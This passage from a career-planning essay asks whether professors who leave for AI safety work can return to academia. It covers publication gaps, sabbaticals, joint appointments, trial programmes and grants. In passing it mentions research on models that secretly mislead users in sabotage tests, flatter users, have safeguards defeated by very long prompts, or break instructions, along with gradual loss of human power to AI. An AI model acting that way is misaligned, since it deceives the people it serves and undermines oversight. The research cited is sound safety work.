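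Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* describes a more relevant group, 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. But it includes part-time jobs, and some of the professors who founded companies kept their university positions. Studies of faculty attrition mostly cover who leaves and why. For example, *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) mentions research by White-Lewis and colleagues on the decisions of 2,289 American faculty to leave their institutions between 2015 and 2019.

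Hiring records give a better idea of what kind of post people get. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys computing departments in North America, and its *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 55 of about 414 people hired in 2025, or 13%, came from industry. Most of them took posts off the tenure track, such as teaching professorships. CRA knows the previous position of 218 new assistant professors. All but about 25 were postdocs, new doctorates or people from other universities, so at most 11% came from industry. Some of the people hired from industry will have been entering academia for the first time. Industrial experience is also more useful to a computing department than to most others.

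The evidence for biology is weak. *Back to School?*, from the biotech news site BioSpace, reports that 12% of respondents to the site's LinkedIn poll had moved from industry to academia, many of them as postdocs. People who had made the move were probably more likely to answer. A former professor who returned as a postdoc would also hold a much lower rank than before.

A low rate of return doesn't prove that returning is hard. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI scientists who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar scientists who moved between universities, so many of them presumably never wanted to go back. A professor thinking of resigning needs to know how many of the people who *tried* to return succeeded, and none of these datasets records applications. *What's Another Year?* (Cheng, 2021) used government surveys to reconstruct the careers of 156,089 doctorate holders, with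 separate categories for tenure-track jobs, other academic jobs, industry, nonprofits and government. Data like these could show how many people left the tenure track and came back, and after how long, but would still leave out the failed applicants.

### What stands in the way

*Moving from biotech to academia* (2025) is a first-hand account by someone who left academia in 2019, worked for a consulting firm and a biotech company, and returned in August 2025 as a tenured associate professor at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science. The writer describes returning as "much harder" than leaving. Universities hire people for their publications, teaching, grants and visibility, while companies care more about products, speed and revenue, and often want to protect their discoveries. Someone can therefore do excellent work in industry for years and have little to put on an academic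 CV.

The gap in publications grows with every year away. Three years after moving to industry, the AI researchers in the Census data were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had moved between universities. These researchers had stayed in the same subject, but a biologist who moves to AI safety might keep publishing steadily and still have no recent biology papers to show a biology department.

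The gap isn't visible at first, because papers take time to appear. Suppose a scientist publishes three papers a year, and after leaving has three more in the first year and one in the second from work that was already under way. A hiring committee that looks at the last five years would see the following (the numbers are invented):

| Years away | Recent home-field papers if the scientist stops | If they publish one a year from the third year |
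| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 |

After one year away, a scientist looks as productive as ever. After three years their recent publication record is thinner but respectable, and by the fifth year it is mostly empty. Publishing one paper a year in the old field hardly matters in the third year, but by the seventh it makes them look like a slow researcher rather than someone who has left.

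Committees also want to know what an applicant will do next. A department offering a tenure-track job is planning for decades and will worry that someone who left once may leave again. A candidate can explain two years in AI safety as an experiment, but seven look more like a change of career. The candidate then has to explain why the old research programme is worth restarting when nobody has continued it. The AI safety papers may not help much with this, even though, by the measure used to find the pivot penalty, a biologist who goes back to citing biology journals has hardly moved.

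Researchers lose their students and grants, by contrast, soon after they resign, and the loss is not much worse after five years away than after two. But unlike a mathematician, a laboratory scientist who wants a new grant needs preliminary results that are hard to produce without a laboratory, which normally comes with the post they are applying for.

Researchers who want to return to a faculty post need an opening, however long they have been away. The American Institute of Physics counted 611 new faculty in American physics departments in 2023–24, across all branches of the subject, and most were tenure-track assistant professors. In computing, the departments surveyed by the Computing Research Association tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 but only 89 associate and full professorships. A former associate professor therefore has to find one of the few senior openings or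 persuade a department to hire them as an assistant professor despite their experience.

The same figures include some good news for very strong candidates. Departments filled only 57 of those 89 senior posts, and across all ranks the most common reason for an unfilled post was that candidates turned the offer down. A department that has had offers turned down might welcome a well-known researcher who wants to come. But the number of tenure-track faculty fell at every rank in 2025, for the first time since at least 2020. The departments planned to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, which may prove optimistic.

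### Mathematics, biology and philosophy

McDowell (1982), in *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles*, linked the harm from interrupting an academic career to how quickly knowledge in the field goes out of date. This is one reason to expect a mathematician, a biologist and a philosopher to have different chances of returning, though the equipment they need and the number of jobs in their field probably matter as much.

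A pure mathematician needs no equipment, and a theorem from 2015 is still true. Mathematicians who leave do lose fluency, the ability to see quickly which approach to a problem will work, but they can probably keep a good deal of it for several years by reading papers and talking to former colleagues. Mathematics therefore used to be among the safest subjects to leave for a while. But it has changed so much since AI began to solve major problems that a mathematician who left in 2024 would now return to a rather different subject.

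Competition for mathematics posts was severe long before that. *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) followed 162 mathematicians who left research postdocs between 2012 and 2015. Only 41 of them (25%) went straight to tenure-track posts in departments that award doctorates, and another 14 got them at American institutions that award only bachelor's or master's degrees. These mathematicians had no gap in their research records. A former professor has proved more theorems than a postdoc, but also costs more to employ and may have no recent research.

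Experimental biologists have the hardest time returning, because they no longer have a laboratory. The university usually has to equip a new one, often for hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a bad hire is expensive. A department might reasonably prefer a postdoc who is still doing experiments. These biologists have a better chance of returning as staff scientists in someone else's group, or as computational biologists, because the programming and statistics they used in AI safety would then count in their favour.

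Philosophers have an advantage over the other two, because some of the questions in AI safety are already philosophical. A paper on what it means for a machine to deceive someone, or on whether an AI system could have interests, can appear in a philosophy journal and count as work in their own field. A philosopher could therefore spend five years at an AI safety nonprofit without a gap in publications. Older work in philosophy also stays relevant for a long time. But someone who spent those years writing internal reports would lose this advantage. Permanent philosophy jobs are also so scarce that even people with excellent records often fail to get one.

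Scientists also don't have to return to the same kind of department. American universities quite often hire people into a field other than that of their doctorate. The writer who returned to Virginia joined a school of data science and got the job "in no small part" because of their experience in industry and start-ups. A physicist or statistician who has worked on AI safety might be more welcome in a computing or data science department than in their old one. They would have tenure and students again, though perhaps not their old subject.

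### What helps

*Moving from biotech to academia* advises preparing for a return long before it is needed. The writer recommends publishing continuously, even as a middle author, as well as keeping the academic CV up to date, giving guest lectures, serving on thesis committees and applying for grants with university researchers. They did much of this themselves. At the consulting firm, they won a small-business research grant with James Madison University, and at the biotech company they worked with researchers at several other universities.

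Continuing to publish in the old field is sensible, but we can't tell how much the papers themselves helped, because the energy and talent that produced them may also have made the writer easy to hire. Publishing in the old field also takes time away from the new career. A scientist who spends one day a week on it has four left for AI safety, and may be less likely to succeed in a field where newcomers already struggle.

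Co-authors who stayed at the university are probably the easiest source of help. They can keep an experimental system running, include the departed scientist in an occasional paper, and write an up-to-date reference. An adjunct or visiting title may provide library access, a university email address and a chance to keep advising a student, but these titles are often unpaid and rarely come with a promise of a later job.

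Some funders offer re-entry fellowships, which pay researchers to retrain after a long break. Among the best documented are those of Britain's Daphne Jackson Trust, whose *Former Fellowsʼ Survey* (2026) covers 297 former fellows. They had been away from research for an average of seven years, and a few for more than twenty. Each had a mentor, a retraining programme and a research project, usually half-time for two years (now three). The trust says that more than 70% of former fellows are still active in research five years after the fellowship ends. One of them, the nuclear physicist Tzany Kokalova Wheldon, returned after four years away and became a professor at the University of Birmingham.

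These results show that people can do good research after a long absence, so a hiring committee that rejects everyone with a five-year gap is probably making a mistake. They don't show how much the fellowship helps, because the trust doesn't compare its fellows with similar applicants it rejected. About a third of former fellows seem to be missing from the survey, and those who gave up research may have been less likely to answer.

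Only 11% of the fellows had been senior researchers or group heads before the break, and nearly two-thirds had been postdocs. According to earlier figures from the Daphne Jackson Trust (2022), 53% of former fellows were on fixed-term contracts and 44% were on permanent ones. A tenured professor who came back this way would return to research, but quite possibly without a permanent contract.

Few scientists who leave for AI safety could use the scheme. It is only for people who took a break of at least two years for family, caring or health reasons, and it awards about 25 fellowships a year across all subjects. Four years at an AI company wouldn't count as such a break. A donor who wanted more established scientists to try AI safety could fund a similar scheme for them. At least some scientists put off by the risk of never getting back would then have one less reason to stay, but the donor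 would have to find universities willing to host those who return.

### Stories of people who came back

None of these sources separates people who left another discipline for AI safety from everyone else. The best-known cases, Daniel Murfet and Jacob Tsimerman, are too recent to show whether researchers who make this move can return to their old field.

Stories of successful returns have the same survivorship bias as the study of physicists who changed topic. A scientist who applies for professorships for three years and then gives up usually has no reason to announce it, and their former colleagues may assume they were happy where they were.

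Suppose 100 professors resign to work on AI safety and, five years later, 60 are content and 40 want to go back. If ten of the 40 succeed, the success rate is 25%, which is the relevant figure for a professor who fears having to return. Calculating it requires knowing about the 30 who tried and failed. Payroll records would show only that 10% of the original group returned, which would make returning look almost impossible. Reading only the stories of the ten who succeeded would suggest that returning takes planning but generally works. Funders that keep track of people who change career could also ask them whether they applied for university posts and what happened.

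### Whether another good job is enough

People who have learned about AI can often get other good jobs, so some consider the move reversible even without a return to the old field. Akcigit and colleagues studied scientists in all fields and found that those who left for industry earned 23% more than comparable scientists who moved between universities. Scientists who leave AI safety with a decent publication record and some programming skill are unlikely to end up poor.

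Senior people also seem to move easily between organisations within AI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, where he was research director and then chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he announces that he is leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research and urges experienced research leaders to apply for his old job. But Irving was already an AI researcher when he made these moves, so a botanist with 18 months of experience in AI safety can't expect the same reception.

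The type of AI safety work also affects how easily a researcher can return. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that companies acquire technical know-how by hiring engineers from employers that already have it. Two years at a leading AI company should therefore be worth more to the next employer than two years of independent work on small grants, though independent researchers are more likely to need another job soon.

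The 63% pay premium for AI scientists is a poor guide to what happens after a failed move, because it describes people who published mainly on AI and moved to industry between 2004 and 2018, mostly by choice. A scientist who needs a fallback in 2026 has usually just failed to get or keep a job in AI safety, and may be competing with hundreds of other applicants with similar skills. AI models also write much of the code that companies once paid newcomers to write. The job-seeker's fear that old jobs in software engineering and cybersecurity wouldn't come back was reasonable, even though demand for the best AI researchers remained enormous.

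A fallback outside AI is safer in that it doesn't depend on AI companies or their donors. A biologist could go to a biotech company, and a statistician to a hospital or a government agency. These jobs draw on what the scientist knew before the move, so the AI safety years may add little to the application. But employers outside universities tend to care less about a gap in publications, which makes this kind of return easier than getting a professorship.

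Even a well-paid fallback job may not offer the freedom, students and security of the old post. Few employers outside universities will pay someone to spend ten years on a question that may have no answer.

We can estimate this in money. Suppose a professor earning $120,000 stays despite being able to earn 23% more in industry. They apparently value the parts of the post other than salary at $27,600 a year or more. At a 10% discount rate, 20 years of that is worth about $235,000, so someone who lost the post and found another job at the same salary would still be that much worse off. If the new job paid 23% more, they might break even. The estimate is rough, since some professors stay because they dislike change or have never had an outside offer, and others would refuse to leave for double the money. But it suggests that a good fallback reduces the loss from a failed move (the L in the earlier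 calculation) but may not eliminate it.

How reversible the move is therefore depends partly on the person. A chemist who had long considered industry, and took the professorship mainly because it came first, could resign knowing that a company job would suit them almost as well. A mathematician who has wanted to spend their life on number theory since the age of 15 could earn twice as much at a bank and still feel they had lost their career. Before resigning, scientists can ask themselves whether they would trade their current post for the likely fallback job today.

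## Sabbaticals, leave and joint appointments

Scientists can work on AI safety for a year or two without resigning if their university will hold or share their post. In the earlier invented example, being able to go back was worth almost $250,000 to a professor whose job search might fail. A sabbatical or leave of absence usually includes the right to return, but the scientist has to arrange it in advance, and some routes give much less protection than others.

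### How the routes work

Universities differ, but the usual terms are roughly these:

| Route | Who pays the scientist | Usual length | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabbatical | the university, often at half pay for a full year | a term to a year | same post |
| Unpaid leave | the host or a grant | a year, sometimes two | same post, if back by the agreed date |
| Secondment | the university, which the host reimburses | a few months to two years | the scientist never stops being an employee |
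| Joint appointment | both employers | set by contract | full-time post only if the contract promises it |
| Visiting fellowship | the host, or the university during a sabbatical | weeks to a semester | depends on the leave it falls in |
| Project in the existing laboratory | the university, with a grant for staff | length of the grant | not needed |

Sabbaticals are the safest way to leave for a while, because the salary continues. Academics at the University of Cambridge earn one term of sabbatical for every six terms they serve. Texas law lets public universities grant half a year at full pay or a year at half pay, but no more than 6% of a university's faculty can be on such leave at once. Faculty on leave may accept research grants, but they can take a job elsewhere only if the governing board decides it would be in the public interest. A Texas chemist could therefore fairly easily spend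 a paid year on AI safety with a foundation's grant, but would need the board's approval to spend it working at an AI company.

Many universities also expect people to come back after a sabbatical. The University of California requires them to work there afterwards for at least as long as they were away. At some other universities, a professor who uses a sabbatical to find a new job and then resigns may have to repay their sabbatical salary.

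During unpaid leave, the university stops paying the professor's salary and often stops contributing to health insurance and a pension. The head of department and the dean usually decide whether to grant the leave, and one of their main concerns is who will teach the courses. A second year normally needs a new request. The right to return ends on the date given in the leave letter, and a university may treat a professor who stays away longer as having resigned.

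An assistant professor also has to ask whether the leave counts towards the tenure clock. Under the AAUP's recommended regulations, a scholarly leave of up to a year counts towards the probationary period unless the professor and the university agree otherwise in writing when the leave is granted. Someone who spends their fourth year at an AI safety institute without such an agreement could come back in year five with a tenure decision a year away and little new work in their home field.

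A secondment suits people who need to keep their pension or employment status, and Britain's AI Security Institute has offered secondments. A joint appointment is harder to set up because the two employers have to agree on who owns inventions, who can delay a publication and whether the professor can later return to full-time work. Many American universities let full-time faculty consult for about one day a week, which is a simpler way to start.

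A biologist with a five-year NIH grant still needs the agency's permission to go on leave for a year, and the grant keeps running in the meantime. But the university still employs the biologist, so students and technicians can usually stay if a colleague looks after the laboratory.

Running a safety project inside the existing laboratory avoids most of these problems. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, studies why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others. His project is one of 27 sharing $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, an average of about $370,000 each, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. A biologist could do something similar by hiring a postdoc who knows machine learning, but couldn't pay for the work with a grant to study cells.

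### Professors who kept a post

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took a year's leave in June 2022 to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He wrote in *OpenAI!* that he planned to work mostly from home in Texas and to keep 30% of his time for his research centre, students and postdocs. He gave up teaching for the year. When a student asked about his course on quantum information, he replied that the people counting on it had given him "more pause than anything else".

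The year was extended to two, so the other 70% of his time came to about 1.4 years of full-time work. His best-known result is a way to mark AI-written text. A language model chooses each word partly at random. Under his scheme, the choices depend on numbers that look random but come from a secret key, and anyone with the key can later test whether the model wrote a passage. The text doesn't get worse, because every word keeps the same probability of appearing. OpenAI never used the scheme, partly because it feared losing customers, as Aaronson recounted in his late-2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. Google DeepMind adopted a very similar one.

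By May 2024 the two people who had recruited Aaronson to OpenAI had resigned, and the company was splitting up his team. Because he was on leave, he could return to Texas that summer as planned. A professor who had resigned to join the team would have had to find another role. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written that month, Aaronson was open to more sabbaticals or consulting of this kind, but expected that his "main identity will always be as an academic". He never wanted to have to censor what he said in public about the problems he worked on.

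Aaronson had intended to return to quantum computing full-time, but his leave at OpenAI changed his plans. He now called his 15 years of avoiding AI safety "a huge mistake". In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave him a large grant to build a group in Austin, and he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on the subject, according to his *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. The group probably wouldn't have existed without the leave, though OpenAI lost a part-time researcher when he left.

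David Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024 while remaining an associate professor at the University of Toronto, which calls this an "extended sabbatical". According to his CV, he led a team of five that built evaluations Anthropic had committed to under its safety policy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* describes the central roles that he and Roger Grosse, another Toronto professor who has worked with Anthropic, had in developing tests for sabotage. In one test, a model helps someone with a task while secretly trying to mislead them.

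Duvenaud's time at Anthropic left no gap in his publications. He lists four refereed papers from 2024, two of which came from work with Anthropic researchers. One is on why models flatter their users, and the other is on how very long prompts can defeat a model's safeguards. He received a research chair worth 500,000 Canadian dollars in 2024 and a renewal of another, worth 750,000, in 2026. He has also continued to work on AI risk, and wrote a paper with David Krueger and others on how people could gradually lose power to AI without a sudden takeover.

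Duvenaud was already in machine learning, so his department could easily judge this work. He had also spent two years as a visiting researcher at Google while a professor. A botanist asking for the same arrangement would have to persuade a department that had probably never shared anyone with an AI company.

Since autumn 2025, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak has worked part-time as a professor at Harvard and part-time on OpenAI's technical staff. At OpenAI he works on alignment, and in January 2026 he wrote about the company's research on "confession", which trains a model to admit when it has broken its instructions. At Harvard he started a graduate course on AI safety, which he is teaching again this autumn (Barak, 2026). The course had 65 students in 2025, but only 35 rated it, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025).

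Barak isn't looking for students or postdocs to advise alone, though he will consider co-advising with a colleague. His part-time post still includes administration, since Harvard's engineering school lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies each spring. Harvard has therefore lost some individual supervision through the joint appointment, but the course introduces far more students to AI safety than one professor could supervise.

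### Short trials for people from other fields

All three men came from computer science, and none had to keep an experimental laboratory running. Jacob Tsimerman, who is on leave from mathematics at Toronto, made a bigger change of field, but he didn't have a laboratory either. The best-documented trials for people outside computing are also for mathematicians.

One was Daniel Murfet's programme in Sydney, which in the end ran for only six weeks, from 3 November to 12 December 2025, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. The organisers thought many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way into the subject. They hoped to work out guiding questions with people at the forefront of AI.

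The programme had two sessions in the first week and twelve in the last. Marcus Hutter lectured on a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, and Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about what happens inside neural networks. Edmund Lau of Britain's AI Security Institute answered questions about the state of technical safety research. His session was probably among the most useful for a newcomer, because he had helped to shape the institute's call for research in learning theory. Some of the programme must have been hard to follow, because an introductory talk on the statistical theory that Murfet uses came only in the final week.

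Six weeks is long enough for a researcher to find out whether the questions interest them and to meet a possible co-author, but too short to show whether they are good at the work. The timing suited Australian academics, whose teaching year was ending, better than those in the northern hemisphere.

The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's former organisation, offers a trial that is closer to a job. It invites people who are strong in mathematics, including theoretical physicists, for about ten weeks at any time of year, and hopes to make full-time offers to those who fit. But it particularly wants graduate students and postdocs. BlueDot Impact's next eight-week fellowship in San Francisco runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027, with flights, housing and food provided, according to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*. Those dates fall during term at most universities, so a professor would need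 leave even for a trial this short.

### Money for a trial

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes awards of $20,000 to $200,000, most of them far below the maximum. The application takes 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about two weeks. Applicants don't need a background in AI safety if they have done strong work in another field.

The grant's conditions suit someone who has left a job better than someone who is keeping one. Grantees have to work full-time on the transition and can't hold even a part-time job. Aaronson's arrangement, which reserved 30% of his time for the university, would apparently not qualify. A professor on full unpaid leave probably would, but one on half-paid sabbatical should ask first. Anyone who takes a full-time job during the grant, including a professor who returns to the university early, has to give back the money that is left.

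Manifund lists several other options as of November 2026:

| Source | Amount | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot rapid grant | up to $20,000 | a small project, event or period of exploration |
| Halcyon Futures transition grant | up to $500,000 | no application form, only an email address |
| Schmidt Sciences fellow in residence | $160,000 | at most three fellows for 2027 |
| AI Forge, from two American government agencies | about $1.5 million for one year | research led by an American university |

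Halcyon, which helps to start new organisations, says it has supported 200 career transitions. The most it offers would replace most professors' salaries for two years or more, but it publishes no criteria, so applicants can't easily tell whether they have a chance. Schmidt's priority subjects include alignment and interpretability, and it will give priority to applications that arrive by 15 December 2026. AI Forge's latest deadline passed on 6 November.

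Professors who want to keep their posts can use grants that go to universities. The AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and has since raised the total to £27 million and awarded the first 60 grants. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported ten one-year awards of $100,000 in Canada, each supporting up to two postdocs. Such an award would let a biologist's laboratory try a safety project, but a postdoc might hesitate to move for a single year. The nonprofit FAR.AI also supports academics, but only those nominated by trusted experts can apply, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

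### Divided attention, secrets and conflicts

People who hold two jobs may do neither well. Suppose meetings and administration take up one day a week at each job, however many hours a person works there. A full-time researcher then has four days left for research, while someone who splits the week equally has a day and a half at each job, or three days in total, which is a quarter less. Leave avoids most of this loss because the scientist does one job at a time. A professor choosing between a year of full leave and two years at half-time will probably learn more from the full leave, but half-time may be better if their students need someone there throughout.

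Confidential work is a bigger problem for people who still have to win tenure or promotion, because a committee can't judge a report it isn't allowed to read. Duvenaud published a good deal while at an AI company, and Aaronson could talk about watermarking even though OpenAI never used it. But Aaronson had signed a non-disclosure agreement and told his readers not to expect proprietary information. Scientists should settle what they can publish before they start, and an assistant professor who can't get that in writing should be very reluctant to go.

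A professor with a company salary also loses some independence from that company, and such independence is among the best reasons for staying at a university. On the web page for his course, *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) warned students that he also worked for OpenAI and told them whom to contact if this troubled them. He added that he would count it a success if they went to work for OpenAI's competitors. Disclosure like this lets students allow for a bias but doesn't remove it. Kolter's case is similar, since he sits on OpenAI's board and the Schmidt programme gives its researchers access to OpenAI's models.

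Aaronson's terms were better for speaking freely. As a temporary contractor he held no shares in OpenAI, so he had less to lose by criticising it, and he believed no agreement prevented him from doing so. He admitted that he couldn't prove OpenAI hadn't hired him mainly for his reputation. OpenAI didn't release his watermark, which suggests that a visiting professor has limited influence on what a company releases, even if his colleagues take him seriously.

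Students are likely to get less attention under any of these arrangements. Aaronson kept the equivalent of a day and a half a week for his centre, students and postdocs. That may be enough for a fifth-year student who is writing up, but a first-year student who still needs a topic may struggle. Professors can reduce the harm by not taking new students in the year before the arrangement starts and by finding each existing student a second adviser. These arrangements are still much better for students than a resignation, because their adviser remains on the faculty and has a return date.

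A year may also be too short to become useful, though Aaronson devised the watermark in less than six months, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. He could do it because the problem called for cryptography, which he knew and most people in AI safety didn't. But more than three years after he started, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute to alignment. A scientist who brings a missing skill may produce something good within a year, but one who has to learn the field from the beginning would do better to treat the year mainly as a test, since the first paper is likely to suffer from the pivot penalty.

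### Commitment as a filter

Some people in AI safety think newcomers should have to give something up. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, a plan for an earlier version of its transition grants, claims the field's biggest bottleneck is "getting the right people to go all-in". On this view, resigning shows dedication, while a scientist on leave may only be curious. People who can't go back may also work harder to succeed.

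*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, takes the opposite view. It argues that it is unreasonable to expect established people to quit for a three-month fellowship with a large pay cut and no job at the end. It proposes inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, then offering grants to those who want to move. A commenter replied that such obstacles might be good because they select for commitment, and that the field underrates such filters, but conceded that family duties can stop even very committed people.

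That concession weakens the argument a good deal, because how hard it is to resign depends on savings, children and laboratories as well as on dedication. Suppose 100 professors are interested in AI safety and 30 of them are dedicated. If the field accepts only people who resign, 12 of the dedicated professors and 7 of the others join. The share of dedicated people rises from 30% to 63%, but the field loses 18 of the 30 people it most wanted.

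Suppose instead that funders pay for trial years, and that 24 of the dedicated professors and 35 of the others take one. If only the dedicated ones stay afterwards, the field gets twice as many of them as it would if they had to resign first. At $100,000 per person for the first year, the trials cost $5.9 million, while supporting the people who resigned would cost $1.9 million. The extra $4 million brings in 12 more researchers, at about $333,000 each. That could be good value for a funder with plenty of money and few experienced supervisors, but a poor use of a small fund.

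The 35 who go back may still be useful to AI safety. The commenter who defended commitment filters was more excited about spreading ideas through a new community than about recruiting a few of its members. A physicist who returns after a year, for example, can teach a course, review papers or notice when a student would be good at safety research.

Treating resignation as a sign of dedication may also select for the wrong qualities. People who overestimate their own chances are among the most willing to give up a secure post, and too many of them would be a problem in a field trying to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Funders can learn more about dedication from what someone does during a trial period, such as whether they finish a dull but necessary experiment.

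### Who can't use these routes

Aaronson, Duvenaud and Barak were well-known researchers whom AI companies wanted, and their universities had good reason to be flexible. A university may refuse the same terms to less prominent professors, especially in a small department where nobody else can teach their courses. Foreign researchers may also face visa restrictions. An American work visa usually covers a particular employer, so a professor who holds one can't simply take leave from a university and start work at a company.

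Some tenured scientists are entitled to take leave but can't sensibly do so. A mouse colony needs care while the professor is away, and a laboratory that depends on one grant may fail to get it renewed if experiments slow down for a year. These scientists can more easily run a safety project alongside their existing work, or wait for a gap between grants.

Assistant professors can sometimes get leave, but they take a larger risk. Even if the university stops the tenure clock, the people who judge their tenure case may see a year away as a lack of interest in the field. A summer visit or a project that also counts in their home field is safer.

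Fixed-term staff have the least protection. Leave can't outlast the contract, so a lecturer with 18 months left who takes a year off would come back to six months of work. A postdoc on somebody else's grant usually can't take leave for a different project, because the grant has to pay for the original one. For both, the best time to try AI safety is when the contract ends, because the job would be finishing anyway. They could apply for a transition grant several months beforehand.
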